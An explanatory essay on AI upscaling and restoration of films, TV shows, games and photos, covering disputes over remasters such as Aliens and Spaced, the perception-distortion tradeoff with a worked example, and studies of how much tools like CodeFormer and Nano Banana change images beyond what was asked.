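The critics mostly looked at faces. Chris Person, in Aftermath's *They Want You To Forget What A Film Looks Like*, found the skin in *Aliens* and *The Abyss* "sterile and waxy". He thought *True Lies* was much worse, with surfaces both too smooth and too sharp, cheeks that looked computer-rendered and paper folders that were too thick at the edges. Film Stories pointed to a shot in *Aliens* where Michael Biehn's eyes look altered, and guessed that the software had detected a face in a dark background and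 tried to enhance it. Film Stories was judging from screenshots, which can mislead. Hunt watched the disc of *True Lies* and thought it looked better in motion than in stills chosen because they looked awful. He still gave the picture a C+, because the grain and detail varied from scene to scene and even within a single frame. That unevenness seems unlikely to have been intentional.

Robert Harris, who restored *Lawrence of Arabia* and *Spartacus*, disagreed. In a forum post, *A few words about Aliens in 4k UHD*, he called himself a purist, acknowledged that the disc had "an entirely new look", and gave the image ten out of ten. He thought the software had removed the grain without reducing the resolution. In a companion post, *A few words about True Lies in 4k UHD*, he wrote that the picture is "absolutely not what the film was upon release" but still highly recommended it.

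Harris gave his reasons in emails to the film site JoBlo, which published them in *Film preservationist Robert Harris defends controversial James Cameron 4K* (2024). He called the discs a "re-visualization" and wrote that if they had been attempts at restoration, "they would fail in all regards". He defended them because Cameron had wanted the changes, the changes applied only to home video, and the original versions survived in archives, so the studio could still make a faithful 4K master without great expense. He also thought the grain came from the limits of the film stock and lenses of the day. He saw a case for leaving a film's grain and colour alone where the filmmakers had planned them in advance. He would probably watch the original version of *Aliens* if given both.

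The survival of the originals is less reassuring than Harris suggests, because people at home can't watch a negative in a vault. *True Lies* had never had an American Blu-ray, so its fans had no untreated high-definition disc to fall back on. Harris's distinction between a planned look and an unwanted limit is more useful, but it can be hard to apply. A cinematographer who picks a fast film stock knows that it is grainy and may light a set with that in mind. Adrian Biddle, who shot *Aliens*, died in 2005, so nobody could ask him how much he had relied on the grain. An AI tool has even less to go on, because it can measure the softness of a frame but can't determine from the frame alone whether somebody missed focus or wanted the shot soft.

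Cameron had little patience with criticism of his remasters. He said he looks at "every shot, every frame", and that people who review his grain structure should get a life, according to JoBlo's *James Cameron opens up about a secret Terminator project, Fantastic Voyage rumors*. His former producer Gale Anne Hurd also thinks the filmmaker should decide. In an interview, JoBlo's *Gale Anne Hurd*, she said everyone should be fine with whatever version Cameron releases because "it's his film!"

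Person thinks a filmmaker can be wrong about how their own film should look, and names Lucas, Cameron and Wong Kar-wai as examples. Wong changed the colours of *In the Mood for Love* when he remastered it. Cameron can hardly be wrong about what he likes today, but he could misremember what he wanted in 1986, and a surviving print or an old colleague might reveal the mistake. If he says that the new version is better, he is giving an opinion, and other people who have seen the film can disagree. Wong avoided the factual question by telling audiences that his remasters were not the same films.

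### When nobody asks the maker

In the Cameron case the maker and the owner wanted the same thing, but those of the British sitcom *Spaced* did not speak to each other about its remaster. Edgar Wright, who directed all 14 episodes, learned from social media on 1 November 2026 that a remastered Blu-ray was coming. Welch (2026) reports in *Edgar Wright Calls AI-Upscaled 'Spaced' Re-Release 'Disheartening' and 'Not Authorized'* that Wright called the news "disheartening" and said that nobody involved in making the show had authorised the disc.

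The crew shot *Spaced* on standard-definition digital tape, so the label, All3Media, had no film negative to rescan and upscaled the tapes instead. Its Amazon listing, quoted in GamesRadar+'s *Edgar Wright says new 4K AI remaster of Spaced releasing next year*, describes "a multi-step process of non-commercial and algorithmic corrections" with a person enhancing the result frame by frame. The listing gives a British release date of 27 February 2027. Its description of the process avoids the term "AI", and a buyer can learn very little from it about how much of the picture the software made up.

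*Director Edgar Wright slams Spaced remaster* (Bennett, 2026) reports that Simon Pegg, who wrote the show with Jessica Hynes, said he had been "completely unaware" of the disc and would have rejected its cover art. Wright also hated the line "From the mind of Edgar Wright" in the publicity, because Pegg and Hynes had written the series and the blurb barely mentioned Hynes. Bennett asked All3Media for comment, but his article of 4 November includes no reply, so the company's position is represented only by its sales copy.

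These complaints are about consent and credit, not the picture, which isn't surprising given that the disc was still months from release. Wright had been pushing for a Blu-ray of *Spaced* for years, so he wasn't opposed to updating the old DVDs. In the terms of the Berne Convention, his objection to the blurb concerns the right of attribution, and the upscaling could involve the right of integrity if it turns out badly. British law gives writers and directors both rights but lets them waive them, and production contracts often include a waiver.

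Letting the maker decide fails in at least two ways. It can allow changes that hide the original from everyone else, as with *Star Wars*, and it doesn't protect makers whom the owner can legally ignore.

### Which first release?

Using the first release as the standard avoids some of the guesswork about what a dead director wanted, because people can compare the surviving prints and tapes. But a first release often took several forms, and perhaps none of them suits the screens people now own.

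*True Lies* reached cinemas as both 35 mm and 70 mm prints, which would not have looked identical. Neither matched the negative, because each stage of copying loses some detail. A modern scan of a negative can therefore show more detail than any cinema audience saw. David Fincher faced this problem with *Se7en* (1995), whose 4K version came out in January 2025. He had said he opposed changing what the film is, but would fix perhaps three to five per cent of it. He pointed out that 4K and high dynamic range expose things that film prints had hidden, and he used AI tools to correct faults in individual shots. Some of those fixes may bring the disc closer to what people saw in 1995 than an untouched scan would. Others plainly change the film to what Fincher wishes he had shot. He drew much less anger than Cameron did, I suspect because viewers had trouble finding the changes.

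Old television shows recorded on standard-definition tape have less detail than a modern screen can display, so a restorer, a streaming service or the television set itself has to enlarge the picture. In 2025 Netflix streamed an AI-upscaled version of *A Different World*, an American sitcom that ran from 1987 to 1993. Viewers soon posted images of distorted faces in the background and posters with garbled lettering. These details were unclear on the tape, and the upscaler had filled them in sharply but incorrectly.

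*Doctor Who* fans have objected to AI upscaling in Blu-ray sets of the old series. A petition about the sets for seasons 13 and 21, *BBC Studios to stop using AI to restore Classic Doctor Who*, says that a programme made on standard-definition videotape doesn't need high-definition detail that never existed, and calls the "restoration" a lie. Burden (2026), in *Did the BBC Apply AI Too Early on the Doctor Who*, separates restoration from improvement, as a conservator might. He writes that the team behind the earlier VHS and DVD releases tried to bring the picture back to what it should have been, not to make it better than it originally was. The petition rejects the aim of adding high-definition detail, but Burden objects to the results so far and expects AI to convert these programmes to high definition properly one day.

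A remaster can leave a low-resolution picture as it is. Danny Boyle shot most of *28 Days Later* (2002) on consumer digital video cameras, and the smeared, harsh picture suits a film about an abandoned London. The 2026 release kept that look instead of making the film seem as if it had been shot on better equipment. This restraint is easy to defend because it matches both Boyle's choice and the first release. *Spaced* had source material of similar quality, but its makers might well have welcomed a cleaner picture.

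*Star Trek: Deep Space Nine* (1993–1999) fits the rule less easily. The crew shot it on 35 mm film, but the producers edited it and added the effects on standard-definition videotape, so the first broadcast was much blurrier than the film in the archive. A proper remaster would require scanning the negatives, re-editing every episode and rebuilding many of the effects. The studio did this at great expense for *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, but not for *Deep Space Nine*, so fans began upscaling their own DVDs. Joel Hruska, a technology journalist, spent much of 2020 publishing his experiments, including the settings he used and the scenes that went wrong.

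The fans' software guessed at detail that a scanner could have recovered from the negative, so it was a poor substitute for proper restoration. The fans used tools similar to Netflix's but have attracted little of the anger that Netflix did. They worked on their own copies and said what they had done, and anyone who disliked the result could still watch the DVD.

### A fog that turned out to matter

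Games test Harris's idea that the effects of a maker's technical limits are acceptable to change. *Grand Theft Auto: The Trilogy – The Definitive Edition* (2021) remastered three games from the early 2000s. Grove Street Games, which did the work for the publisher Rockstar, used AI to upscale many of the textures, the flat images that cover objects in a game. Players found new spelling mistakes on shop signs. A giant hexagonal nut above a doughnut shop called Tuff Nut had become round, which spoiled the pun.

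The loss of the fog in *San Andreas* is more instructive. The PlayStation 2 could draw only the nearer part of the landscape, and haze hid the rest. Newer machines don't have this limit, so the remaster removed the haze. Players on a hilltop could then see across the whole map, and what had felt like an entire state looked like a model village. Harris's test would require removing the haze, since the hardware had forced it on the designers. But they had built the map around it, and by the time the game came out it served an artistic purpose. The same may be true of some film grain.

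Rockstar apologised within about a week of the release and promised to resume selling the older versions on PC. It had withdrawn them from digital stores shortly before the release. A 2024 update added a "classic lighting" option that restored some of the old atmosphere.

### Which audience?

Rockstar was following its audience when it apologised, and Turner thought he was following his when he had black-and-white films colourised. Owners like to let the audience decide because it is also their market, but viewers rarely agree on what they want.

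Burdick saw viewers disagree about restoration long before AI tools arrived. In an interview reposted in the forum thread *Should the use of AI be allowed for film restoration?*, he remembers an early digital clean-up for VHS. Some people told him it was the most beautiful tape they had ever seen, while others were indignant and said, "If the negative is scratched, then we should see that scratch." Hunt expected a similar split over *True Lies*, with casual fans happy to have a clear upgrade and enthusiasts unhappy about the processing.

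Nobody in these disputes has good evidence of how large each group is. Petitions and forum threads come from people who care enough to compare screenshots. When Shout Factory released an upscaled set of the *Wallace & Gromit* films, the complaints came from Reddit, according to JoBlo's *Wallace & Gromit fans appalled by the AI upscaling*. Most buyers of any disc say nothing in public, which could mean they like it, haven't noticed the changes or have stopped watching it.

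Taste also depends on what people are used to. In Aftermath, Person worries that phones already smooth and sharpen every snapshot, so a growing share of viewers see the processed look as normal. If he is right, remastering works to suit audience taste would reinforce that taste, because each smoothed release would further accustom viewers to the look. He offers no data, and tastes have moved the other way before. Colourised films drew large audiences in the mid-1980s, but the novelty wore off and the business shrank in the following decade.

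Audiences can be good judges of whether they enjoy a film, but they can't reliably tell whether it has changed unless they can compare it with the earlier version. Jackson's *They Shall Not Grow Old* (2018), which colourised and smoothed footage from the First World War, moved many viewers who could not know which details the cameras had recorded. Person, who looked closely, saw grain clinging to the soldiers' faces like scales while the areas around them were clean.

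### A voice on a cassette

Jackson's company also supplied the software for "Now and Then", which the surviving Beatles released in November 2023. John Lennon had recorded the song on a cassette at home in the late 1970s, singing at a piano, and the tape had an audible hum. The other three tried to finish it in 1995 but gave up because the piano drowned out his voice in places and they could not turn it down without turning down the voice too. George Harrison also didn't think much of the song.

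In June 2023, Paul McCartney mentioned that AI had helped with a last Beatles record. The software had separated John Lennon's voice from the other sounds on a tape, but many people assumed that a computer had imitated him. Such a program learns from many recordings what voices and instruments sound like. It then estimates how much of the sound at each moment and frequency belongs to each, and keeps the part that belongs to the voice. It can make mistakes where the voice and instruments overlap, but the performance is still Lennon's own. McCartney soon clarified that nobody had artificially created anything, and much of the alarm subsided.

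Lennon's voice is the most faithful part of the record. McCartney and Ringo Starr added new parts around it, including a slide guitar solo in Harrison's style, and borrowed backing vocals from old Beatles songs. They also left out a section of Lennon's demo. "Now and Then" is therefore a new work containing a carefully recovered old performance, rather than a remaster. The two surviving members wanted it and the families of the other two agreed, which is as close as anyone could get to the makers' consent. But Lennon never heard the arrangement, and Harrison had lost interest in the song when he last worked on it.

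Person objected to the music video, which places old footage of Lennon and Harrison alongside the elderly McCartney and Starr, an effect he called "tremendously weird". The video shows Lennon in a room he was never in, whereas the record uses his singing for what it was.

### Where the disputes agree

The people in these cases disagree about grain, colour and who is in charge, but hardly anyone defends plain errors. Burdick himself said that turning the tool up all the way would make a film "look like garbage". When Universal prepared new 4K transfers of the *Jaws* sequels, AI upscaling marred the disc of the third film, according to Film Stories' *Jaws 3 4K Ultra HD Blu-ray*, and JoBlo describes background extras turned into monsters. None of the three rules would justify this, because the makers didn't film monsters in the crowd, the first audiences didn't see any, and present audiences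 don't want them.

They also agree, more than they seem to notice, about what to call the altered versions. Harris admired the *Aliens* disc and the *Doctor Who* petitioners hate theirs, but both refuse to use the word "restoration", for the same reason. Congress turned to labeling in 1988, and McCartney reassured his listeners by telling them exactly what the software had done. All3Media's phrase "algorithmic corrections" had the opposite effect, because fans thought it was meant to hide something.

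Access to the earlier version also matters. Lucas asked for it in 1988, and *Star Wars* fans have since asked him for the same thing. Much of the anger in these disputes arises because altered versions replace the originals. Harris was relaxed about a smoother *Aliens* because he believed the grainy version was safe.

If the earlier version stays available and the new one is labeled accurately, a single release no longer has to satisfy all three rules. The maker is the best source on what they wanted, provided someone asks. Surviving prints, tapes and games are the best evidence of what people first saw or played. Neither settles which version is more enjoyable, but viewers can decide that for themselves. Harris said he would happily own both versions of *Aliens* and choose between them according to his mood, but the *True Lies* disc didn't give buyers that choice.

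## Why can a restored image not be both as accurate and as natural-looking as possible?

Where a tape or print has lost detail, the most accurate restoration and the most natural-looking one are usually different pictures. Better software reduces the difference but doesn't eliminate it. Selling two versions of a film lets viewers choose between them, but each version is still subject to this limit.

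An upscaler that averages the possible originals produces a blurry image that is never badly wrong, while one that picks a single possibility produces a sharp image that often is. For the unclear posters in *A Different World*, no restored image could show a sharp word without a greater risk of being badly wrong than the blur.

### Two measures that pull apart

*The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) turns this intuition into a theorem. It first separates two properties that people tend to group together as "quality".

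Distortion is the measured difference between a restored image and the undamaged original. The usual measure is squared error, which is the squared difference between each restored pixel and the original pixel, averaged over many images. Squaring makes one large error count more than several small errors that add up to the same total, so this measure favors cautious guesses that fall between the plausible originals.

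Perceptual quality is how closely an image resembles natural, undamaged images, regardless of what the original looked like. Blau and Michaeli define it as the distance between the distribution of pictures a tool produces and the distribution of real pictures, where a smaller distance is better. A distribution includes how often each kind of picture occurs. This matters because a tool's pictures can each look plausible but be unnatural as a group. If a tool gave every father in a torn portrait a wedding ring, each picture might look real, but anyone who saw a thousand of them would notice that every father wore one. When the two distributions match exactly, even a perfect judge shown a single picture can do no better than chance at telling whether it is real or restored.

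A tool can easily score perfectly on either accuracy or naturalness and terribly on the other. For example, it could ignore a damaged family photograph and return a random real photograph from an archive. The result would look perfectly natural but would not show the user's family.

The theorem applies whenever damage has destroyed information needed to recover the original with certainty. There is then a limit to how accurate a method can be at each level of naturalness, and a method that has reached the limit can improve on one measure only by getting worse on the other. This holds for any measure of distortion, although Blau and Michaeli found that the tradeoff tends to be milder for measures that compare content instead of individual pixels. The tradeoff is steepest at the two ends, where a tool already close to the lowest possible error has to give up a lot of naturalness for a little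 more accuracy, and a tool whose pictures already look almost real has to give up a lot of accuracy to look slightly more natural.

### One lost pixel

Blau and Michaeli proved that the limit exists and described its general shape. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, found the exact curve for squared error combined with one particular distance between distributions:

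D(P) = D* + (max(P* − P, 0))²

- P is the distance from real images that we are prepared to accept. At P = 0 the restored images are, as a collection, indistinguishable from real ones.
- D(P) is the lowest average squared error that any method can achieve while staying within that distance.
- D* is the lowest error achievable by a method that ignores naturalness. That method returns the average of all the originals that could have produced the damaged file.
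- P* is the distance between those averaged pictures and real ones.

The "max" matters only when P is larger than P*. The bracket is then zero and the error stays at D*, because making the image look less natural than the average doesn't make it more accurate.

The distance is the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far the values in one collection must move for it to match the other. Of all the ways to move them, the calculation uses the one with the smallest average squared length per move. The distance is the square root of that average.

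Suppose a scan of a woodcut has lost one pixel. Every point on the print was either black ink (−1) or white paper (+1). The missing pixel is equally likely to have been either, and the rest of the scan gives no clue which it was.

The most accurate guess is 0, a mid-grey, because it has the lowest average squared error. It is off by 1 whether the pixel was black or white, so its squared error is always 1 and D* = 1. But no real pixel in the woodcut is grey. Turning these greys into a realistic mixture of black and white would mean moving every value by 1, so P* = 1 as well.

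A restorer who wants a realistic pixel can toss a coin to choose between black (−1) and white (+1). Half the time the guess is right and the error is 0. Otherwise it misses by 2, for a squared error of 4, so the average squared error is 2. A compromise is to toss the coin but guess −½ or +½ instead. This guess misses by ½ if the sign is right and by 1½ if it is wrong.

| Guess | P | Average squared error | Formula |
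|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 + (1 − 1)² = 1 |
| −½ or +½ at random | ½ | (0.25 + 2.25) ÷ 2 = 1.25 | 1 + (1 − ½)² = 1.25 |
| −1 or +1 at random | 0 | (0 + 4) ÷ 2 = 2 | 1 + (1 − 0)² = 2 |

All three guesses lie on the curve. A restorer can also do worse than the curve, for example by always guessing white. Its average error is 2, the same as for the coin toss, but its results are unnatural as a collection because they contain no black. A restorer that always gives the father a wedding ring has the same problem.

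No real pixel has the compromise value of ½ either, so a judge who knew that woodcuts are black and white would detect it every time, just as with the grey. The compromise scores better than the grey on Wasserstein distance because ½ is closer to a real value. Whether it also looks more natural to a viewer depends on the picture, so the middle of the curve is not automatically the sensible choice.

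### What a better model can change

Most damage leaves some evidence of the original. Suppose the neighbouring pixels in the woodcut suggest the right colour nine times out of ten. A model that hasn't learned to use them can still do no better than guess grey, with an average squared error of 1. A better model uses them to guess 0.8 of the way from grey to the suggested colour. That guess misses by 0.2 nine times in ten and by 1.8 the other time, for an average squared error of 0.36.

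Perfect naturalness also adds much less error with the better model, raising it by about a ninth instead of doubling it. The model can output pure black or pure white, whichever the clue favours. It is wrong one time in ten, with a squared error of 4, so its average error is 0.4, and it still produces black and white equally often. The formula gives the same result: D* is 0.36 and P* is now only 0.2, so the error at P = 0 is 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.4.

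No model can get below 0.36, however large it or its training set is, because the surviving pixels are misleading one time in ten and nothing in the file shows when. Going lower requires new evidence, such as a second impression of the woodcut or, for a torn family portrait, another photograph of the father taken the same year. The new evidence in effect gives the restorer a different and easier problem.

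Many image generators use a third method, drawing one picture at random from all those that could have produced the damaged file, in proportion to their probability. For the woodcut, this means following the clue nine times in ten and going against it once. The collection still looks natural, but the error is 0.72, exactly twice the lowest possible error. Blau and Michaeli used this method to prove that perfect naturalness never requires more than twice the minimum squared error. Freirich and colleagues showed that it often requires less, as it does here, so random drawing is usually less accurate than it could be.

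Choosing the most probable picture doesn't always work, though it did for the woodcut. Blau and Michaeli tested it by adding noise to images and then trying to remove it. Each image was made up of 100 small squares, most containing a handwritten digit and some blank. Averaging gave blurry digits. Choosing the most probable square gave more and more blanks as the noise increased, because the blanks were all identical, while the probability of a digit was split among many slightly different versions.

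### Why some invention is unavoidable

A restorer sees only the damaged file and so can't distinguish between two originals that would have left the same file. If a tear has removed a father's hand from a print, the print looks the same whether or not he wore a ring. A natural-looking restoration has to show the hand either with a ring or without one, so any rule the restorer follows will sometimes be wrong. Skill can make mistakes rarer where the evidence is good, but where there is no evidence, a realistic detail is an invention even if it happens to be correct.

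In *Looks Too Good To Be True*, Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) call realistic details that were absent from the original hallucinations. They first measure how much the possible originals vary given the damaged file. No restoration method can remove this uncertainty, because the damage destroyed the information that would resolve it. They then prove that if a method's output is perfectly realistic, the uncertainty about its error is at least twice as large.

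"At least twice" is consistent with the earlier result that squared error at most doubles, because the two results concern different things and Cohen and colleagues also set a stricter test of realism. Their restorer's output has to look natural for each damaged file separately, and vary as much as the possible originals do. The model that always follows the clue in the woodcut would fail this test because it never returns the less likely colour.

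The theorem leaves one honest option, which is to give up on making the result look natural. Conservators have done this for decades. Filling the missing corner of a portrait with a muted tone is much like guessing 0 for the lost pixel. Nobody mistakes the patch for part of the picture, and it is never badly wrong. Tratteggio is a cleverer version that looks natural from across the room but openly artificial up close. Text has no equivalent of a neutral grey between two possible words, so an editor who won't guess the word lost in the grandmother's letter has to leave a marked gap.

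### Real tools and the curve

Nobody can calculate D* or P* exactly for photographs, because nobody knows the full distribution of real ones. Researchers instead run many tools on the same test pictures and measure how distorted and how natural the results are. Blau and Michaeli did this with 16 upscalers that enlarged shrunken photographs to four times their width and height. No tool had both the lowest distortion and the most natural results under any of the six distortion measures tested. The tools with the most natural results had nearly double the squared error of the most accurate ones, which is about what the theory allows.

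Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2022) artificially damaged 3,000 portraits and compared seven tools for repairing them, including their own, CodeFormer, in *Towards Robust Blind Face Restoration with Codebook Lookup Transformer*. On a standard measure of pixel error, five of the seven produced faces that were further from the originals than the damaged pictures were. The restored faces looked far better, though, and most were also easier for face-recognition software to match to the right person. One tool, PULSE, produced faces that scored well for image quality, but the software found them slightly less similar to the originals than the damaged pictures were.

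A tool can sit well above the curve, making more errors than its level of realism requires. Freirich and colleagues took two existing upscalers, one built for accuracy and one for natural looks, and averaged their pictures pixel by pixel. Under their formula, blending the two ideal extremes reaches every point on the curve. With real tools, one such blend had almost the same error as a third upscaler but looked more natural, so the tradeoff doesn't explain why the third tool's pictures looked less natural.

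More recent researchers still accept the limit and try to get closer to it. *Flow Straight to Reality* (2026) calls the tradeoff strict and proposes a method that restores a face in as few as three steps while improving on the balance earlier tools achieved. Tools can still improve a lot in this way, and this will make many of the details they invent more plausible.

### Fidelity settings

Developers choose a point near the trade-off curve between accuracy and natural appearance, even if they don't think of it that way. Many train a tool with a score that adds up two penalties, one for differing from the original and one for looking artificial. The more weight they give the second penalty, the more the finished tool favours sharp pictures over softer but more accurate ones. Users don't normally see this weight.

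CodeFormer was an early tool that let users adjust a version of this trade-off between accuracy and natural appearance. The software learns a "codebook" of 1,024 entries from high-quality photographs of faces. Given a damaged face, it predicts which entries belong in each cell of a 16-by-16 grid and draws a clean face from them. A weight called w, from 0 to 1, controls how much information from the damaged picture also goes directly into the drawing. At 0 the face comes from the codebook alone, which favours a clean result, while at 1 the damaged picture has the most influence, which favours fidelity. The default is 0.5, so users who don't change it get a compromise that Zhou and colleagues chose.

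In the test on damaged portraits, raising the fidelity setting from its lowest value (w = 0) to its highest (w = 1) improved the average match with the right person's face only from 0.58 to 0.60, on a scale where the original scores 1. Even the highest setting couldn't restore a likeness that the damage had removed.

CodeFormer's weight, w, also corresponds only roughly to a position on the trade-off curve, because the curve measures closeness to the lost original, whereas w controls closeness to the damaged picture. These nearly coincide when damage is light, but with heavy damage a high w carries blur and blotches into the result, and Zhou and colleagues recommend a low one. In conservation terms, w offers fidelity to the surviving object, which a user could easily mistake for fidelity to its original state. Quality and fidelity also need not conflict if the tool still has room to improve.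 *Towards Unsupervised Blind Face Restoration using Diffusion Prior* (2024) reports that CodeFormer, after further training, produced its best results for both quality and fidelity at w = 1.

Newer research comes closer to offering continuous control over the balance between accuracy and realism. In *Flow Map Denoisers*, Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra (2026) trained one model with a setting that ranges from the averaged picture to a fully realistic one. They proved that the model follows the ideal trade-off curve exactly for a simple bell-shaped distribution. They saw similar behaviour, but did not prove it, when the model removed noise from photographs of faces. They describe the right balance as "strictly user-dependent", which is a good argument for giving users access to the setting.

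Commercial products, by contrast, have been moving toward higher fidelity. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Generate images with high input fidelity* introduced a setting called input_fidelity for developers using its image models, and recommended "high" for edits involving faces or logos. The default was "low", according to OpenAI's technical reference, so faces were preserved less closely unless a developer knew to change the setting. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide says that a later model, gpt-image-2, processes every input at high fidelity and that developers can't change this. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide*, which covers a newer generation, tells developers to leave the setting out.

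Users of these newer models have to ask for fidelity in words. The guide suggests writing "change only X", listing what must stay the same, and then checking whether the model complied. Current image models follow such instructions with varying success. If part of a picture must stay identical pixel for pixel, the guide advises pasting the approved edit into the original file. This is sound advice for the family portrait because pasting a repaired corner into the untouched scan can't alter anyone's face.

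The theorem applies even less directly to OpenAI's input fidelity setting than to CodeFormer's weight. OpenAI describes input fidelity as the effort a model makes to match the features of the input image, and an edit such as recolouring a mug has no lost original to measure the result against.

### What the curve leaves out

The theorem compares a restoration with a lost original, and someone has to decide what that original was. If it is the fresh print of the 1930 portrait, an accurate restoration keeps the blur on the youngest daughter's face, but if it is the girl as she looked in the studio, the blur counts as damage and the tool should estimate her face. The theorem applies equally well to both, so it gives no basis for choosing between them.

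Naturalness also depends on which real images are used as the standard, and in practice these are the pictures the tool was trained on. CodeFormer was trained on 70,000 photographs with few faces in profile, and it handles profiles badly. A tool trained mainly on modern digital photographs might treat the grain and soft focus of a 1930 print as faults, even though real prints from 1930 looked like that.

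Looking natural is also different from looking attractive. Zhou and colleagues measured image quality with MUSIQ, a program that scores a picture without comparing it to the original. CodeFormer's restored faces averaged 73.79, while the undamaged photographs averaged 72.02. By the theorem's standard, nothing can look more natural than real photographs, so a tool designed to score higher than they do has begun to improve on them.

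The formula for distortion doesn't include the maker's intention. A restorer who sharpens a face that was soft on the fresh print adds distortion, even if the photographer would have approved. Similarly, a perfectly accurate copy of the slightly out-of-focus take on James Cameron's negative is also out of focus.

That negative was also undamaged, and for an undamaged work there is no tradeoff. Nothing has been lost, so the best guess at the original is the original itself. D* and P* are then both 0, and the formula gives an error of 0 at every level of naturalness. Leaving the scan alone would have kept it both perfectly accurate and perfectly natural. Garbled lettering on an old videotape may be excusable because information was lost, but the waxy skin in *True Lies* is not, because the software changed detail that the film had recorded.

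## How much do AI image tools change beyond what was asked?

Current image tools often change undamaged parts of a picture that nobody asked them to change. The tradeoff between accuracy and naturalness justifies some invention where information is missing, but not redrawing a face in a sharp portrait or replacing the sky over an intact street. To measure such changes in restoration, researchers usually give a tool a damaged picture and compare the repair with a clean version. For requested edits, such as recolouring a coat, they check whether everything except the coat stayed the same.

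### Restoration by general-purpose models

Google's Nano Banana models draw, edit and repair pictures on request, whereas older restoration software usually does one job. In *Is Nano Banana Pro a Low-Level Vision All-Rounder?*, Zuo, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared the Pro model with specialised tools on 40 datasets covering 14 tasks, including upscaling and removing rain, haze and shadows. They used simple fixed instructions and didn't select the best of several attempts, so a user who adjusts the instructions or tries several times might get better results.

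Their main measure of fidelity was PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), which puts the squared error between a restored picture and the original on a logarithmic scale. A higher score is better, and a drop of 3 decibels means about twice the squared error. The last column below converts the gap in PSNR back into squared error.

| Task | Nano Banana Pro | Best specialised tool | Squared error compared with best tool |
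|---|---|---|---|
| Upscaling | 20.29 | 24.58 | about 2.7 times |
| Removing light artificial rain | 26.05 | 41.71 | about 37 times |
| Removing heavy artificial rain | 21.10 | 32.40 | about 13 times |
| Removing shadows | 20.67 | 35.37 | about 30 times |

These gaps exaggerate what a viewer would notice. Many of the rain removers were trained on images with the same kind of artificial rain as the test images, and Nano Banana Pro was not. PSNR also compares pictures pixel by pixel, so it counts a perfectly drawn building as wrong if it has moved slightly to the left. Nano Banana Pro sometimes caused such shifts by widening the frame and adding a strip of made-up scenery around the edge, though the strip is itself an unrequested change. In upscaling, perfect naturalness requires at most twice the lowest possible squared error, so the need to look natural can't explain the whole gap.

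A no-reference score rates a picture without comparing it to an original. One such score, NIQE, measures how closely a picture's statistics resemble those of natural photographs. Nano Banana Pro had the best NIQE score of the upscalers tested on all three test sets, but it never came first on the other two no-reference scores that Zuo and colleagues used for upscaling. The numerical evidence that its enlargements look better is therefore weaker than the NIQE result alone suggests.

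The model was instructed to remove rain without changing the colour, lighting or atmosphere, but in one scene it also cleared away the mist. When it removed haze, it sometimes put a vivid blue sky over an overcast scene. It restored blurred logos and digits correctly when their shapes were still recognisable, but it turned badly blurred Chinese characters into sharp ones that were wrong or didn't exist. Many people would like the clear air and blue sky, but these are improvements rather than faithful restorations, and the instruction in the rain test had ruled out such changes.

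Zuo and colleagues conclude that the model suits old photo restoration and casual photography but not work where fidelity is critical. Fidelity is also critical when restoring family photographs, though, because a wrong face in a great-grandmother's only portrait matters a good deal to her descendants.

### Asking the model to be faithful

Sun, Yin and Dong (2026), in *Can Nano Banana 2 Replace Traditional Image Restoration Models?*, tested whether better-worded prompts reduce unrequested changes. They wrote 12 prompts, half of which asked the model to preserve the original content or people's identities. They tried each on 35 images and counted severe departures, such as an added object or a badly distorted shape. Prompts without the request for fidelity averaged two such cases each, or about 12 in 210 restorations, while prompts with it averaged half a case, or about 3 in 210. The difference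 is encouraging, but the numbers are small and the count leaves out subtler changes, such as a slightly different nose.

The prompt that scored best on all three no-reference measures scored worst on all three measures of fidelity. Its wording called for a "clean and detailed photograph" with clear facial features and realistic skin tones, with no instruction to preserve anything. Its squared error was nearly 40% higher than that of the most accurate prompt, which called for realism and the original structure. Adding a request for fidelity raised the average PSNR of the short prompts but slightly lowered that of the long ones. Such requests therefore seem to prevent gross inventions better than they keep fine detail accurate.

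All 12 prompts were at least 26 words long and described what to do with faces, so the study can't show how the model would respond to a short request like "enhance this". However, the result for the prompt that asked only for a clean, detailed picture isn't reassuring.

Sun and colleagues also ran four of the prompts three times on each image and found few statistically significant differences between the runs. They tested whether one run scored consistently higher or lower than the others, which is unlikely when all three use the same settings. This test could miss large changes in individual pictures, and they did find cases where a repeated run changed an object's colour or structure. A user who dislikes one result may get different invented details by trying again.

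### What the raters rewarded

Sun and colleagues then compared Nano Banana 2 with four specialised restoration models. It came a close second on PSNR, with 22.54 against 22.74, and first on two other measures of similarity to the original. It came fourth of five on MUSIQ, a no-reference score. Nano Banana Pro had shown nearly the opposite pattern, trailing on fidelity. The difference may reflect real progress, but the two studies used different pictures and comparison models. All four comparison models in the later study were generative models that invent detail.

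The researchers warn that the fidelity scores depend mainly on structure and brightness, so a picture can score well despite having the wrong colours or invented texture. On close inspection, the researchers found that the specialised models kept closer to the colours and fine detail of the damaged picture.

Twenty participants rated five models' restorations of 20 images from 0 to 5 for overall visual quality, and Nano Banana 2 had the highest average. Participants rarely marked a picture down for shifted colours or an altered background. In one restoration, the model added a person who wasn't in the original, but the result still came second of the five, with 2.8 against the winner's 3.05. It also had the clearest text, which may have helped its score.

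The researchers had asked participants about quality, not faithfulness, so the participants weren't careless. Sun and colleagues admit in their appendix that a single overall score can't capture the balance between quality and faithfulness, and they recommend rating the two separately. Developers who rely on overall ratings to choose between versions of a model risk favoring versions that invent attractive details.

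### The ON1 photographs

AI changes to people's faces caused a public dispute in March 2026, after the software company ON1 announced Restore AI, a feature of its Photo RAW MAX editor, and sent journalists 73 examples. PetaPixel's *ON1 Restore AI Turns Old Family Photos into Grotesque Nightmare Fuel* (2026) reported that the tool seemed to redraw each picture from scratch. Large faces had gained makeup, hair and more conventionally attractive features. Small faces had messy eyes and inhuman lines, and some people in a group portrait had changed so much that their relatives probably wouldn't recognise them.

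Dan Harlacher, ON1's head of product, told PetaPixel that the results were early and that the company had applied face restoration to every picture. He said users of the finished product would be able to control this feature, and that turning it off was sometimes better for tiny or blurry faces. ON1 later apologised, saying it had included some examples by mistake and that the tool was meant to be one step in a longer process.

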